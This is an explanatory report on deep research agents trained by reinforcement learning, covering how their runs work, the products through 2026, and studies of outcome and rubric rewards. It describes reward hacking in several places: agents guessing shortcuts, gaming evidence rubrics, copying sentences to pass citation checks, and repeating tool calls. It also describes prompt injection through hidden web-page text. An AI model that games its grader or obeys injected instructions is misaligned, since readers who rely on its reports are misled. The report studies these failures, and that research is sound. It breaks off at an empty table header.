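# Deep research agents trained with reinforcement learning, and how far their reports can be trusted

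## What deep research agents are and how a run proceeds

A deep research agent is a language model with tools for searching and browsing the web. It works on one question for minutes or hours, gathering evidence over many steps, and then writes a report with citations. Google launched the first product called Deep Research in December 2024, and OpenAI and the search company Perplexity followed in February 2025. By November 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity all had a deep research mode. According to *Deep research para executivos* (2026), a guide for managers in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, typical jobs are mapping competitors, sizing a market or collecting what has been published about a regulation, work that used to take an analyst days.

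Most questions to a chatbot don't need deep research. The model answers from what it learned in training, or runs a quick search and summarises a few results. OpenAI's *Search and deep research* recommends quick search for a single fact or document, and deep research for complex or ambiguous questions that require combining information from many sources.

Companies train many of these agents by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A grader, often another language model, assigns the scores. People who read the reports may need things that no grader checks.

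### One question, followed through a run

Suppose a city health official asks a deep research agent whether low-emission zones, which charge or ban the most polluting vehicles, have reduced hospital admissions for childhood asthma. One attempt to answer, from the question to the final text, is a run. Research papers also call it a trajectory or a rollout.

The agent begins with a plan. According to Google's *Gemini Deep Research*, the system breaks the question into smaller sub-tasks and shows them to the user, who can change them. Here the sub-tasks might be to find out which cities have such zones and since when, what happened to the air and to admissions there, and what else changed in the same years. ChatGPT now works similarly. It may first ask clarifying questions, and then it proposes a plan that the user can edit, according to *Deep research in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for the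 current version.

A language model only produces text, so an ordinary program has to carry out its commands. The model writes a command, such as a search, and the program runs it and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes some reasoning about the result and another command, and the loop repeats. A search returns titles and short extracts; the agent picks one, opens the page, scrolls, and notes what seems relevant to the question. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a safety document, lists the basic skills as searching, clicking, scrolling and interpreting files, plus running Python code for calculations and graphs.

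Suppose the first useful page is a study of one city that covers only two years and mentions that a smoking ban took effect in the same period. The agent now has two new things to look for, a longer follow-up and the effect of the ban, neither of which was in the plan. Choosing new searches based on what it reads separates a deep research agent from a program that runs ten fixed searches and summarises the results. Haas and Basu Mallick (2025), in *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, describe a cycle in which the agent formulates queries, reads the results, identifies gaps in what it knows, and searches again.

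The agent's context budget is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that it may read and write in one run. Google reports that a session can involve hundreds of pages, and that Gemini handles them with a one-million-token window and a retrieval system that brings back earlier material when needed. An agent with less room has to replace old pages with notes. If its note on the asthma study omits the words "two years", the agent will not have them when it writes the report unless it opens the page again.

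The loop has no fixed stopping point. In Google's account, the model itself decides when it has enough information, and the company trades completeness against computing cost and the user's waiting time. OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2025), that a run takes 5 to 30 minutes. It also found that the agent did better on an internal set of expert-level tasks the more it browsed and reasoned. Haas and Basu Mallick saw the same pattern with Google's agent. Stopping early can therefore make a report less accurate, and the user has no easy way to notice, because a report based on six pages can look as finished as one based on sixty.

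The agent then writes the report. Gemini looks for themes and inconsistencies in the material, chooses a structure, and may critique its draft several times. The agent also adds citations, which in OpenAI's case can point to specific sentences or passages in a source. A language model generates the link the same way it generates the sentence, so the citation can be wrong even if the sentence is right. For example, the cited page may exist and discuss low-emission zones but not contain the figure.

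The official receives a document with a table of contents, a list of the sources used and a history of the agent's activity. The history is useful for checking the report, but it doesn't necessarily show the agent's original reasoning. In the 2025 version of ChatGPT's deep research, users who followed the run on screen saw summaries of that reasoning written by a second, smaller model.

Web pages also enter the same stream of text as the user's request, so the agent may follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a page, for example to recommend a certain product. Security researchers call this prompt injection. When OpenAI tested such attacks using text, between 1.5% and 4% succeeded before it added safeguards, and at most 0.5% did afterwards. Attacks that involved images succeeded up to 18.5% of the time before the safeguards and at most 2.6% afterwards, with fewer than 40 test cases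 per attack. OpenAI expected some real attacks to be more advanced than the ones it tested.

### One agent or several, an answer or a report

In a single-agent design, one model does the whole run in one growing text. In the alternative design, a lead model called an orchestrator splits up the question and assigns the parts to sub-agents. Each sub-agent searches and reads within its own context limit, then sends back a short summary. For the asthma question, one sub-agent might research London, another the German cities, and a third the air-quality measurements.

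The orchestrated design is faster because the sub-agents can work in parallel, and together they can read far more than would fit into one context. However, the orchestrator writes about pages it may never have opened, and if a sub-agent misreads a study, the error looks like any other finding to the orchestrator.

Google's system has features of this design. A planner and a set of task models share a record of the state of the work, the planner determines which sub-tasks can run in parallel, and a single failure does not force the whole run to start over. OpenAI has moved in the same direction with its general chatbot. According to the *ChatGPT release notes*, since October 2026 the GPT-6 Pro model can put several agents to work on different parts of a task, and the user can open each finished part to see what the agent did.

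Whichever design they use, agents face two very different kinds of task. "In which month did London's Ultra Low Emission Zone start?" is a short-answer search task. It has one correct answer, April 2019, so a grader only needs to check whether the agent's answer matches. Benchmarks such as OpenAI's BrowseComp consist of much harder questions of this type. The official's question about asthma calls for a report, which has no answer key. Two good reports on it could choose different studies, weigh them differently and reach different conclusions. Both kinds of task involve much the same searching, which is one reason to hope that practice on short answers will carry over to reports. But an agent can find the right month without having to represent disputed evidence fairly, as the asthma report requires.

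### The products, from 2024 to late 2026

Google announced Deep Research for paying subscribers on 11 December 2024 (Citron, 2024, *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*). It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Exactly a year later, Google rebuilt it on Gemini 3 Pro and let outside developers put the agent in their own software. The newest versions date from 21 April 2026 and use Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) presents two agents: Deep Research, which is quicker and cheaper, and Deep Research Max, which uses more computation for searching and revising and suits jobs that can run overnight. Both can draw on private databases as well as the open web.

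OpenAI launched its deep research on 2 February 2025, at first only for subscribers to its most expensive plan, with up to 100 queries a month. It ran on an early version of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had not yet released. A lighter version that ran on the smaller o4-mini followed in April. In July 2025 the company built the same abilities into ChatGPT agent, which combined deep research with Operator, an earlier agent that could click and type in a remote browser (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). The original deep research stayed in the menu as a separate option.

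OpenAI's deep research has outlasted ChatGPT agent, the product that was meant to absorb it. By September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page said the agent was no longer available and directed users to ChatGPT Work, a general agent for long office tasks that OpenAI had introduced in July (OpenAI, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*, 2026). In February 2026, deep research moved to the GPT-5.2 model and got a new interface that let users restrict a run to trusted websites and interrupt it midway (TestingCatalog, 2026). On 9 September 2026, OpenAI extended it to ChatGPT Work and to its coding agent Codex, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. In late November, the version in ordinary ChatGPT ran on OpenAI's latest models by default.

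According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company shut off developers' access to its specialised models, o3-deep-research and o4-mini-deep-research, on 23 July 2026. The page lists a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the substitute for both. Measurements of the two older models are still evidence of what this kind of training can produce, but they are weaker evidence of what a user gets today.

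Perplexity launched its Deep Research tool on 14 February 2025. In the launch post, which Gilbane (2025) reproduced, the company promised dozens of searches and hundreds of sources per question, and free access for everyone. Engadget's *Perplexity has its own ‘Deep Research’ tool now too* (2025) reported that free users got up to five queries a day. In *Introducing Perplexity Deep Research* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison judged that the Google, OpenAI and Perplexity products all did effectively the same thing. Anthropic's Claude has since gained a mode called Research, which combines information from the web with a user's own email, calendar and documents.

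Open systems matter because outside researchers can inspect whole runs, change the reward and train again, which they can't do with the agents inside ChatGPT or Gemini. One example is Tongyi DeepResearch, which Alibaba's Tongyi Lab released in September 2025. Anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

### What reinforcement learning rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times. Each run receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model so that runs with higher rewards become more likely. If three of eight runs on the London question are rewarded for answering April 2019, training reinforces whatever those three did, including any careless step that happened to do no harm, because the reward applies to the whole run.

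Trainers want to reward reports that are correct, complete and well supported, but nobody can measure these qualities directly. So trainers use a proxy reward, something measurable that stands in for them. A crude example would be the share of sentences in the asthma report that carry a link.

A simple program can count a report's links, but assessing most other qualities requires reading the report. Trainers usually give this work to a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output. A judge model might check the asthma report against a list of written criteria, such as whether it covers at least two cities and whether it considers other causes. It can't check whether the cited pages support the report's claims unless it also receives those pages.

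Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve, or that harm, the goal it stands for. An agent whose reward counts links may learn to attach one to every sentence, including sentences that the linked page does not support. This does not require any intent to deceive, because runs with more links score higher and training makes higher-scoring runs more common.

OpenAI and Google have both disclosed that they use reinforcement learning to train their deep research agents. OpenAI trained the o3-based agent on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, with a model grading the runs against known answers or rubrics. It called the training "end-to-end", meaning that the reward shaped the whole run and engineers did not script each step. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, the product's leads said they expected reinforcement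 learning to be a critical part of building the most powerful agents. Google's product page mentions training for planning, research and synthesis but gives no method. Haas and Basu Mallick gave more detail about the December 2025 agent. They credited "multi-step reinforcement learning for search" and wrote that Google had trained the underlying model to reduce false statements and maximise report quality, but they did not explain how Google measured quality.

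The companies have been vaguer about how they trained the current versions. Haas and Tadepalli describe teaching the 2026 agents to consult varied sources and weigh conflicting evidence, but they don't name a method. OpenAI's current help page doesn't mention training. Alibaba disclosed the most, in a technical report that describes the stages of Tongyi DeepResearch's training, which include reinforcement learning.

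The report is useful to the health department official only if it is safe to rely on without redoing the research. If the official has to open forty links and then search for what the agent missed, the report has served only as a list of sources. Training rewards what a grader can check, and a grader may check for a matching answer, a satisfied criterion or a link in the right place without checking whether the evidence is sound. It is therefore unclear whether heavier training on long browsing tasks makes reports more trustworthy, or just better at satisfying the grader, with less benefit to the reader or none.

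OpenAI warned at launch that its agent could invent facts, draw wrong inferences, struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour, and fail to convey how uncertain it was. A safety test for social stereotypes illustrates the last problem. It mixes questions that the given text answers with questions that it leaves open, for which the correct response is that the answer is unknown. Deep research was right on 95% of the first kind and 63% of the second. Training that rewards answers but never rewards admitting ignorance would produce this pattern. But OpenAI found the same reluctance to answer "unknown" in o1-preview, an earlier reasoning model without the browsing training, so this result alone does not show that training on web research is the cause.

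## Training on questions with short answers, and the shortcuts it rewards

OpenAI built new sets of browsing tasks to train its first deep research agent. Some tasks had a known answer, and others were open-ended, with a rubric listing what a good response should contain. A reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering, graded the responses. OpenAI did not say how many tasks of each type it used.

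The mix matters because "you get what you optimize for". Josh Tobin, one of the product's leads, told Sequoia Capital that this is probably the number one lesson of machine learning. In the same interview, Isa Fulford said that OpenAI also tried during training to make sure citations were correct. So the company's reward seems to have covered more than the final answer, but outsiders can't tell how much more.

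Open research projects have mostly used a narrower reward. *EG-GRPO* (2026) describes the typical method as training an agent on machine-written questions that take several steps to answer, and rewarding it only if its final answer matches the known one. Because these projects publish their rewards and results, they are the best evidence of how this kind of training affects an agent.

### Writing questions that are hard to answer and easy to mark

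An agent needs thousands of practice questions that take a long search to answer. Few exist on the web, and paying people to write them is expensive. *DeepDive* (Lu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) generated its questions from knowledge graphs, which are databases of people, places, organisations and other entities, linked by facts such as "Kingston is in Ontario".

A program starts at one entity and follows five to nine links through the graph. It keeps to entities with a moderate number of links, because very popular ones make the answer predictable and obscure ones lead nowhere. One attribute of the last entity, such as a name or a date, becomes the answer. A language model then turns the path into a question and blurs the clues, so that an exact year becomes a range and a name becomes a vague description. GPT-4o with a basic search tool tries each question four times, and the researchers throw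 out any it solves even once. This left 3,250 questions, and they used 2,234 of them for reinforcement learning.

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) includes one of these questions, which asks which body took over a certain road in the early 1970s. The clues to the road begin with a charity that raises money for three health organisations. One of them is a hospital whose name suggests "God's guesthouse", in a city known for its stone buildings. The next clues are the city's buses, its bus depot and a major highway near the depot. The road was once a scenic stretch of that highway, beside a large international river. The answer is the St. Lawrence Parks Commission.

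The question is hard to answer but easy to mark, because a judge model only has to compare two names.

However, comparing names doesn't show how the agent found the answer. The last few clues are nearly enough to identify the answer, so an agent can look for a scenic road beside a border river, find out who took it over, and never learn which charity or city the question meant.

### The outcome reward and GRPO

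An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. In its simplest form it is 1 if the answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. Most of the projects described here feed this reward into Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that compares several runs on the same question. GRPO gives each run a number called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

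Training makes the actions in that run more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change.

Suppose an agent attempts the road question eight times and gets it right twice. In one correct run, it works through the whole chain, identifies the city as Kingston, Ontario, and confirms each clue. In the other, it guesses the city, skips to the road and happens to be right. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each wrong run gets an advantage of about −0.58. Both correct runs get 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73, so training reinforces the lucky shortcut as strongly as the careful run.

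Standard GRPO also gives every step in a run the same advantage, whether or not the step finds evidence. *STAMP* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 83.5% of the steps in correct runs produced none of the evidence that the question called for, while 7.0% of the steps in incorrect runs produced some. GRPO therefore reinforces many steps that found no evidence and discourages some that did. Not all of the 83.5% were wasted, since a search that finds nothing can still rule out a possibility.

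If all eight runs are correct, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are all zero. The agent then learns nothing from that question, even if half of the correct answers were guesses.

### What outcome-only training did to one agent

Zhang and colleagues tested whether these shortcuts matter in practice. They started with an open model with 30 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They first trained it to imitate 832 successful runs by a stronger model, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They then trained it in several ways on the 2,234 questions from Lu and colleagues. One version received only the outcome reward, while another also received credit for evidence through a citation-aware reward they designed. They repeated the experiment with a model of 4 billion parameters.

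During reinforcement learning, each run had a context budget of 64,000 tokens, and runs that exceeded it received no reward. After training, the researchers tested the agents on BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of questions with short, hard-to-find answers, using budgets of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

| Agent | BrowseComp at 64,000 tokens | BrowseComp at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30B, supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2% | 20.5% |
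| 30B, then outcome reward | 16.0% | 18.9% |
| 30B, then citation-aware reward | 17.9% | 24.8% |
| 4B, supervised fine-tuning only | 7.7% | 14.1% |
| 4B, then outcome reward | 12.9% | 14.7% |
| 4B, then citation-aware reward | 13.9% | 17.5% |

At the training length, the outcome reward clearly helped, raising the 30B agent's BrowseComp score from 12.2% to 16.0%. At twice that length, the agent scored 18.9% after reinforcement learning, slightly below the 20.5% it scored before. This drop is weak evidence by itself, because 1.6 points is about 20 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, and chance alone could produce a difference of that size. The 4B agent's score at the doubled length rose from 14.1% to 14.7%.

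Results on the other three benchmarks were also mixed. With the larger budget, outcome-only training lowered the 30B agent's score on xbench-DeepSearch from 54.3% to 52.0%. It raised the agent's score from 24.7% to 26.1% on a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp and from 50.8% to 51.1% on GAIA, a test for general assistants. The 4B agent gained 0.9 points on the Chinese test but lost 3.0 on xbench-DeepSearch and 4.9 on GAIA.

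The clearer pattern is that the agents gained less from a larger budget after outcome-only training. Doubling the budget added 8.3 points to the 30B agent's BrowseComp score before reinforcement learning, but only 2.9 points after outcome-only training. The 4B agent's gain fell from 6.4 points to 1.8. Training had made both agents better at finishing within the limit but less able to use extra time.

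The zero reward for runs that went over the budget may be one reason, since it encourages an agent to stop early. But the citation-aware agents were trained under the same rule, and the 30B one still gained 6.9 points from the larger budget. Under both rewards, the number of tool calls (searches, page openings and keyword lookups) fell at the start of training. It then kept rising under the citation-aware reward, while under the outcome reward it rose slightly and then kept falling.

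Zhang and colleagues also measured how much evidence supported the 30B agents' answers. They took BrowseComp questions that all the agents solved within 64,000 tokens and split each into its separate facts, an average of 10.1 per question.

| Average per question | Supervised fine-tuning only | Then outcome reward | Then citation-aware reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages cited | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
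| Facts with every entity named | 8.0 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Of those, facts that the cited pages support | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Of those, facts linked to the answer | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

After outcome-only training, the agent cited fewer pages and supported fewer facts. The cited pages also backed a smaller share of the facts that the agent had filled in with names, about 71% compared with about 78% before reinforcement learning. The declines are modest, but they are all in the direction expected from the eight-run example.

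In the published runs on the road question, the outcome-only agent stopped after 21 rounds. It guessed that the stone-built city might be Ottawa, decided that the transfer of the road was the part that needed a source, and gave a correct answer citing two Wikipedia pages. The citation-aware agent took 41 rounds, identified the city as Kingston and cited eight pages.

The same habit led to a wrong answer on a harder question from BrowseComp, which asks for the nationality of a journalist whom a spy had helped to research a novel. After 37 rounds, the outcome-only agent settled on David Ignatius, an American columnist who writes spy novels. It cited a page confirming that Ignatius is American, but ignored most of the clues about the spy. The citation-aware agent took 54 rounds to find the right answer, Australian. It correctly identified the journalist as Godfrey Blunden and the spy as Nadezhda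 Ulanovskaya, a Soviet officer. A reader who clicked on the outcome-only agent's first citation would have found a real page that supported the sentence, and might well have believed the wrong answer.

### Whether rewarding answers teaches searching

In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined how agents search after outcome-only training. They trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia, with a reward of 1 for an exact match. They then looked for three faults: answering without searching, repeating the same query, and issuing a malformed or empty query.

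The smaller agent committed at least one of these faults in 23.36% of its runs. In those runs, its searches found the correct answer 43% of the time and it gave the correct answer 20% of the time, compared with 64% and 52% in the other runs. Some of that gap may be due to harder questions provoking more faulty searches. But when the researchers trained the agent first to retrieve text containing the answer and only later to give the answer, the faults fell to 6.96% of runs and accuracy rose from 36.0% to 40.3%. A different reward could therefore remove faults that the outcome reward had left, though the experiment doesn't establish that the outcome reward caused them.

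Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, found that guesses can earn a reward even when the evidence is impossible to find. Like many earlier projects, they used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia as the agent's only source. It lacked documents needed for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. The agent rewarded only for its final answers still answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once. On 831 of them, every run was correct, so the advantages were zero and training had nothing to reinforce. The other 866, about 10% of the training set, had both correct and incorrect runs, so training probably reinforced answers from memory over failed searches.

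Adding the missing documents raised scores by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between the training methods compared. An agent's searches retrieved 41.7% of the known supporting documents before outcome-only training and 37.2% after it, although the searches overlapped less with one another. Yet the outcome reward gave the most accurate answers in three of five comparisons with methods that assign credit to individual steps. Outcome-only training can therefore make answers more accurate without helping the agent find more evidence.

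Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Clearing the FoG*, found that retrieval of supporting facts improved slightly instead of declining. Their agents answered questions by querying a knowledge graph, so the researchers knew exactly which facts supported each answer. Reinforcement learning without a reward for evidence raised the share of these facts that the agents retrieved, from 70.6% to 72.9% on one benchmark and from 49.9% to 51.4% on another. Adding a reward for each supporting fact raised the shares to 78.3% and 58.6%, and the agents also gave more correct answers.

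Training on questions with short answers doesn't always make an agent search less. The best counterexample is a 32B agent that Lu and colleagues, who also made the road question, trained with a reward based mainly on the final answer. Reinforcement learning raised its BrowseComp score from 9.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 15.3%, and the agent used more tool calls. Lu and colleagues used the same 2,234 questions as Zhang and colleagues, but they started from a different model and slightly reduced the reward when an agent's queries resembled one another. They reported that their agent tended to search too much.

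An agent can also search more without being more careful. In *SFR-DeepResearch*, Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues (2025) found that their 8B agent's tool use rose rapidly during training while its test scores collapsed. The agent was repeating the same call. Long runs had dominated the training updates, even when they failed, because they contain more steps. The researchers fixed this by dividing each run's advantage by its number of steps.

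An outcome reward can even increase the use of evidence. *DataTrace* (2026) describes agents that trace errors in company data back to their cause. When the agents were rewarded only for correct answers, a measure of correct but ungrounded answers fell from 0.62 to 0.29. The proposed explanation is that agents were more likely to answer correctly when they looked at the evidence, so training reinforced that behavior more often.

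This explanation fits how GRPO works, and it may account for much of the disagreement. A careful run and a shortcut get the same advantage if both succeed, but they may not succeed equally often. Suppose half of an agent's runs are careful and half are shortcuts. If 60% of the careful runs and 20% of the shortcuts give the right answer, three quarters of the runs that training reinforces are careful, compared with half if both succeed 40% of the time.

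For web search, Xu and colleagues found that agents were right in 69.1% of the runs in which they verified a relation between entities that the question required, and in 18.0% of the runs in which they found none of the expected evidence. Rewarding correct answers should therefore favour careful searching. But easy questions inflate the first figure, because on them agents are more likely both to find the evidence and to answer correctly. A tight context limit also discourages careful searching, because a careful run that exceeds the limit gets no reward.

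### Paying for evidence as well as answers

The citation-aware reward that Zhang and colleagues designed adds a bonus for evidence. Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts, with placeholders for the entities that the question leaves unnamed. One fact in the road question would be "city X is famous for its stone buildings". After each run, a judge model checks these facts against the agent's final response:

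1. It looks for the name of each hidden entity. A fact stays in the running only if the response names every entity in it, so an agent that never says which city it has in mind gets no credit for facts about the city.
2. It reads the text that the agent retrieved from the pages it cites, and decides whether that text supports the fact with the names filled in. Only 20 cited links count, so the agent can't win by citing everything it opened.
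3. A program then checks whether the supported fact connects to the final answer through a chain of other supported facts. A well-documented fact about an unrelated city earns nothing.

The evidence score is the share of facts that pass all three checks. The researchers divide it by the best score in the group, so that the best-supported run has a score of 1, and combine it with the outcome reward:

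reward = 0.7 × outcome + 0.3 × outcome × evidence score

The outcome also appears in the second term, so a wrong answer still gets a reward of 0, however well the agent documents it, while a correct answer gets at least 0.7.

In the eight-run example, suppose the careful run has an evidence score of 1 and the shortcut run has a score of 0.4. Their rewards are 1 and 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82. The group's mean falls to about 0.23 and its standard deviation to about 0.40.

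| Run | Outcome reward | Advantage | Combined reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and correct | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.95 |
| Shortcut and correct | 1 | +1.73 | 0.82 | +1.49 |
| Each of the six wrong runs | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.57 |

Training still reinforces the shortcut, but less than it reinforces the careful run. On a question this hard, even a correct guess with no evidence would have an advantage of about +1.30. The reward discourages shortcuts only on questions that the agent nearly always gets right. If all eight runs were correct and only one was a shortcut, with the same scores as before, the shortcut's advantage would be about −2.65, compared with zero under the outcome reward alone.

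The combined reward still had a sizeable effect. With the larger budget, the 30B agent scored 24.8% on BrowseComp, against 18.9% with the outcome reward alone. The difference is about 75 questions, too many to attribute to chance in the test. It also beat the outcome-only agent on the other three benchmarks. Its advantage in supported facts is less impressive, because the researchers counted those facts with much the same checks they had used as the reward. The outcome-only agent never trained on those checks, so this objection does not apply to its decline in supported facts.

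Even after citation-aware training, the evidence is still far from complete. On questions the agent solved, it linked only 5.2 of 10.1 facts to its answer on average. It could also accept a source that didn't match a clue. One clue in the spy question was that the spy's husband blew his cover in Asia to a group of foreign officers. The agent noticed that its source described an old acquaintance instead of the officers, but still counted the clue as confirmed.

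### How the evidence rewards went wrong

Zhang and colleagues retrained the 4B agent with parts of the reward removed or changed. Without the check that facts connect to the answer, its BrowseComp score fell from 17.5% to 15.1%, and its GAIA score from 50.2% to 44.0%. The researchers had designed the reward to prevent shortcuts, but without this check the agents learned to game the rubric, a form of reward hacking, by finding entities that fitted single facts but had nothing to do with the answer. On the road question, an agent could name any stone-built city and cite a page confirming that it is built of stone.

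Removing the requirement to name the hidden entities lowered the BrowseComp score less, to 16.5%. Giving the evidence bonus to wrong answers lowered it to 13.3%, below the 14.1% the agent scored before any reinforcement learning. Early in training, a group often contains few correct runs, so a wrong but well-cited run could score above the group's average and receive a positive advantage. Raising the evidence bonus's share of the reward from 0.3 to 0.5 did not help either. The agent scored 17.0% on BrowseComp and only 42.4% on GAIA, and the researchers concluded that the extra weight distracted it from finding the right answer.

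Simpler evidence rewards have failed too. In the first stage of training, Wang and colleagues rewarded their agent for retrieving any text that contained the correct answer. After about 50 training steps, retrieval kept improving but the share of correct answers dropped abruptly, so they had to switch to rewarding answers before the drop. Sun and colleagues rewarded their agent every time it retrieved a supporting fact, even one it had already found. The agent fetched a known fact again in 29.4% of its queries, compared with 8.6% when they rewarded only the first retrieval of each fact.

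The judge model is another possible weak point. Zhang and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones and found that it judged 97.7% of the hidden entities and 95.1% of the facts correctly. But they checked only ten runs, all by the agent before reinforcement learning. An agent trained against a judge for thousands of runs may have found the kinds of claim that the judge wrongly accepts, and this check could not detect that.

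### From short answers to reports

Zhang and colleagues also had their agents write reports for DeepResearch Bench, a set of doctoral-level research tasks. A judge model scored the reports for comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well they followed instructions. The 30B agent scored 37.5 after supervised fine-tuning, 39.3 after outcome-only training and 42.0 after citation-aware training. The 4B agent scored 33.8, 34.8 and 37.5. By this judge's scores, training on questions with short answers also improved the agents' reports.

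The outcome-only result is more worrying. After reinforcement learning, the 30B agent's reports scored higher, but on short questions it cited fewer pages and supported fewer facts. Citation support wasn't among the four qualities the judge scored, so the higher score doesn't mean the reports were safer to rely on.

The citation-aware reward is also hard to use directly for training on reports, because it relies on synthetic questions that list every fact a correct answer must satisfy. The question about low-emission zones and childhood asthma has no such list. It doesn't include the points that a smoking ban in the same years could explain a fall in admissions, or that two years of data may be too few. Someone has to decide that a good report should cover these points, and write them down, before a judge model can reward an agent for covering them.

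## Training on full reports graded by rubrics

Two good reports on low-emission zones and childhood asthma can reach different conclusions, so trainers can't reward a report for matching a known answer. If they used one as the model answer, they would penalise the other for every difference, even harmless ones. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) says long reports are hard to evaluate because they lack reference answers.

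A rubric lists what any good report on the question should do. A judge model marks each criterion separately, and the marks add up to the reward. As *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, this gives partial credit. Eight mediocre reports will usually get different rewards, so GRPO can reinforce the better ones, whereas it has nothing to reinforce when all eight runs on a short-answer question fail.

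### Turning a rubric into a number

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, used rubric rewards to train an open agent with 8 billion parameters, which they also named DR Tulu. They presented the work at ICML, a machine learning conference. The judge model gives each criterion a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1, and each criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault:

score = sum of (weight × mark) over all criteria ÷ sum of the positive weights

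Suppose the rubric for the asthma question has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Mark | Weight × mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares admissions in at least two cities | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Considers other causes, such as a smoking ban | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Says how many years each study covers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Presents a correlation as proof that the zone worked | −2 | 0.5 | −1 |

The products add up to 3 and the positive weights to 6, so the report scores 0.5. Without the fault it would score 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67. A report that met none of the first three criteria and had the fault in full would score about −0.33.

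The judge model sees the question, the report and one criterion, but not the pages the report cites. A report could therefore earn full marks on the first criterion with invented figures for two cities. The wording of a criterion can prevent some of this. Any number satisfies "says how many years the London study covers", whereas "says that the London study covers only two years" includes the fact to check. Shao and colleagues call the second kind of criterion assertive. Only 22% of criteria were assertive when a language model wrote them from memory, compared with 56% when it first read search results.

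### Criteria that change during training

DR Tulu started as Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The researchers first had it imitate about 16,000 example runs, most of them generated by GPT-5. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions that call for long answers, with rubrics that changed as the agent did:

1. Before training, a program searches for each question, and a language model writes the first criteria from the results. These criteria stay in use throughout. (For about 4,000 of the questions, an existing dataset supplied them.)
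2. At each training step, the agent makes eight runs on the same question.
3. GPT-4.1 compares the eight runs and writes a few new criteria. Positive ones describe strengths or new information that the current rubric misses, and negative ones describe faults.
4. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, marks every report against the old and new criteria, and GRPO updates the agent.
5. A program deletes any added criterion on which all eight reports got the same mark. Of the rest, it keeps at most five for each question, choosing those whose marks vary most.

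The deletions remove no training signal at that step, because a criterion that every report meets adds the same amount to every reward, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean. If all eight reports mention a smoking ban, the criterion for mentioning it can't be used to distinguish better reports from worse ones.

Such differences can disappear quickly under fixed rubrics. *DRACO* (2026) tested fixed and changing rubrics on agents doing long tasks. With fixed rubrics, the average reward rose to about 95% within about 25 training steps and stayed there. With changing rubrics, it stayed between 67% and 74%, so the agents still had something to learn. But the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) warns that changing rubrics make an agent's scores at different stages hard to compare, because a higher score may only mean that the criteria became easier.

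Shao and colleagues added three smaller rewards. The first is for correctly formatting the answer, the citations and the search commands. The second increases with the number of searches, up to three. The third is for citations, and a judge model checks whether the cited text is relevant to each claim and whether it supports the claim fully, partly or not at all. A claim that needs a citation but has none scores 0. These checks make up 60% of the citation reward, and the other 40% is the share of citations that point to text the agent retrieved.

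### How copying beats the citation reward

An agent can do very well on the citation checks by copying a sentence verbatim from a page it retrieved and citing that page, because the source then fully supports the claim. Shao and colleagues list this way of raising citation precision as an example of reward hacking. A report built from copied sentences would pass a citation check but still leave the health official to work out why two studies disagree.

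Negative criteria are meant to keep reports from gaining reward by copying passages. If three of the eight reports consist largely of copied passages, GPT-4.1 can detect how they differ from the other five and add a criterion that penalises copying. Those three reports then lose rubric reward, which offsets what they gained from their citations.

The researchers demonstrated this kind of correction on a different fault. They trained a model on a single request, to write a survey of a technique for supplying language models with retrieved documents. The only initial criterion was that the response mention the first paper on the technique. Some responses unexpectedly contained Python code. When the rubric could change, it gained criteria against irrelevant code, and the code became less common than under the fixed rubric.

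This remedy can discourage a bad habit while it is spreading, but not once every run has it. If all eight reports copy equally, they get the same mark for copying and the program deletes the criterion. GPT-4.1 is also instructed to leave out criteria that apply equally to every response. *RubricArmor* (2026) similarly objects that changing rubrics respond only to behaviour the agent has already shown in training. Timing also matters, because rubric gaming tends to set in late in training, according to *Rubric Dropout* (2026).

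### What the training achieved

Shao and colleagues tested the agent on four benchmarks that require long answers: ScholarQA-CS2 (scientific literature), HealthBench (medicine), ResearchQA (academic questions in many fields), and DeepResearch Bench.

| Agent | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
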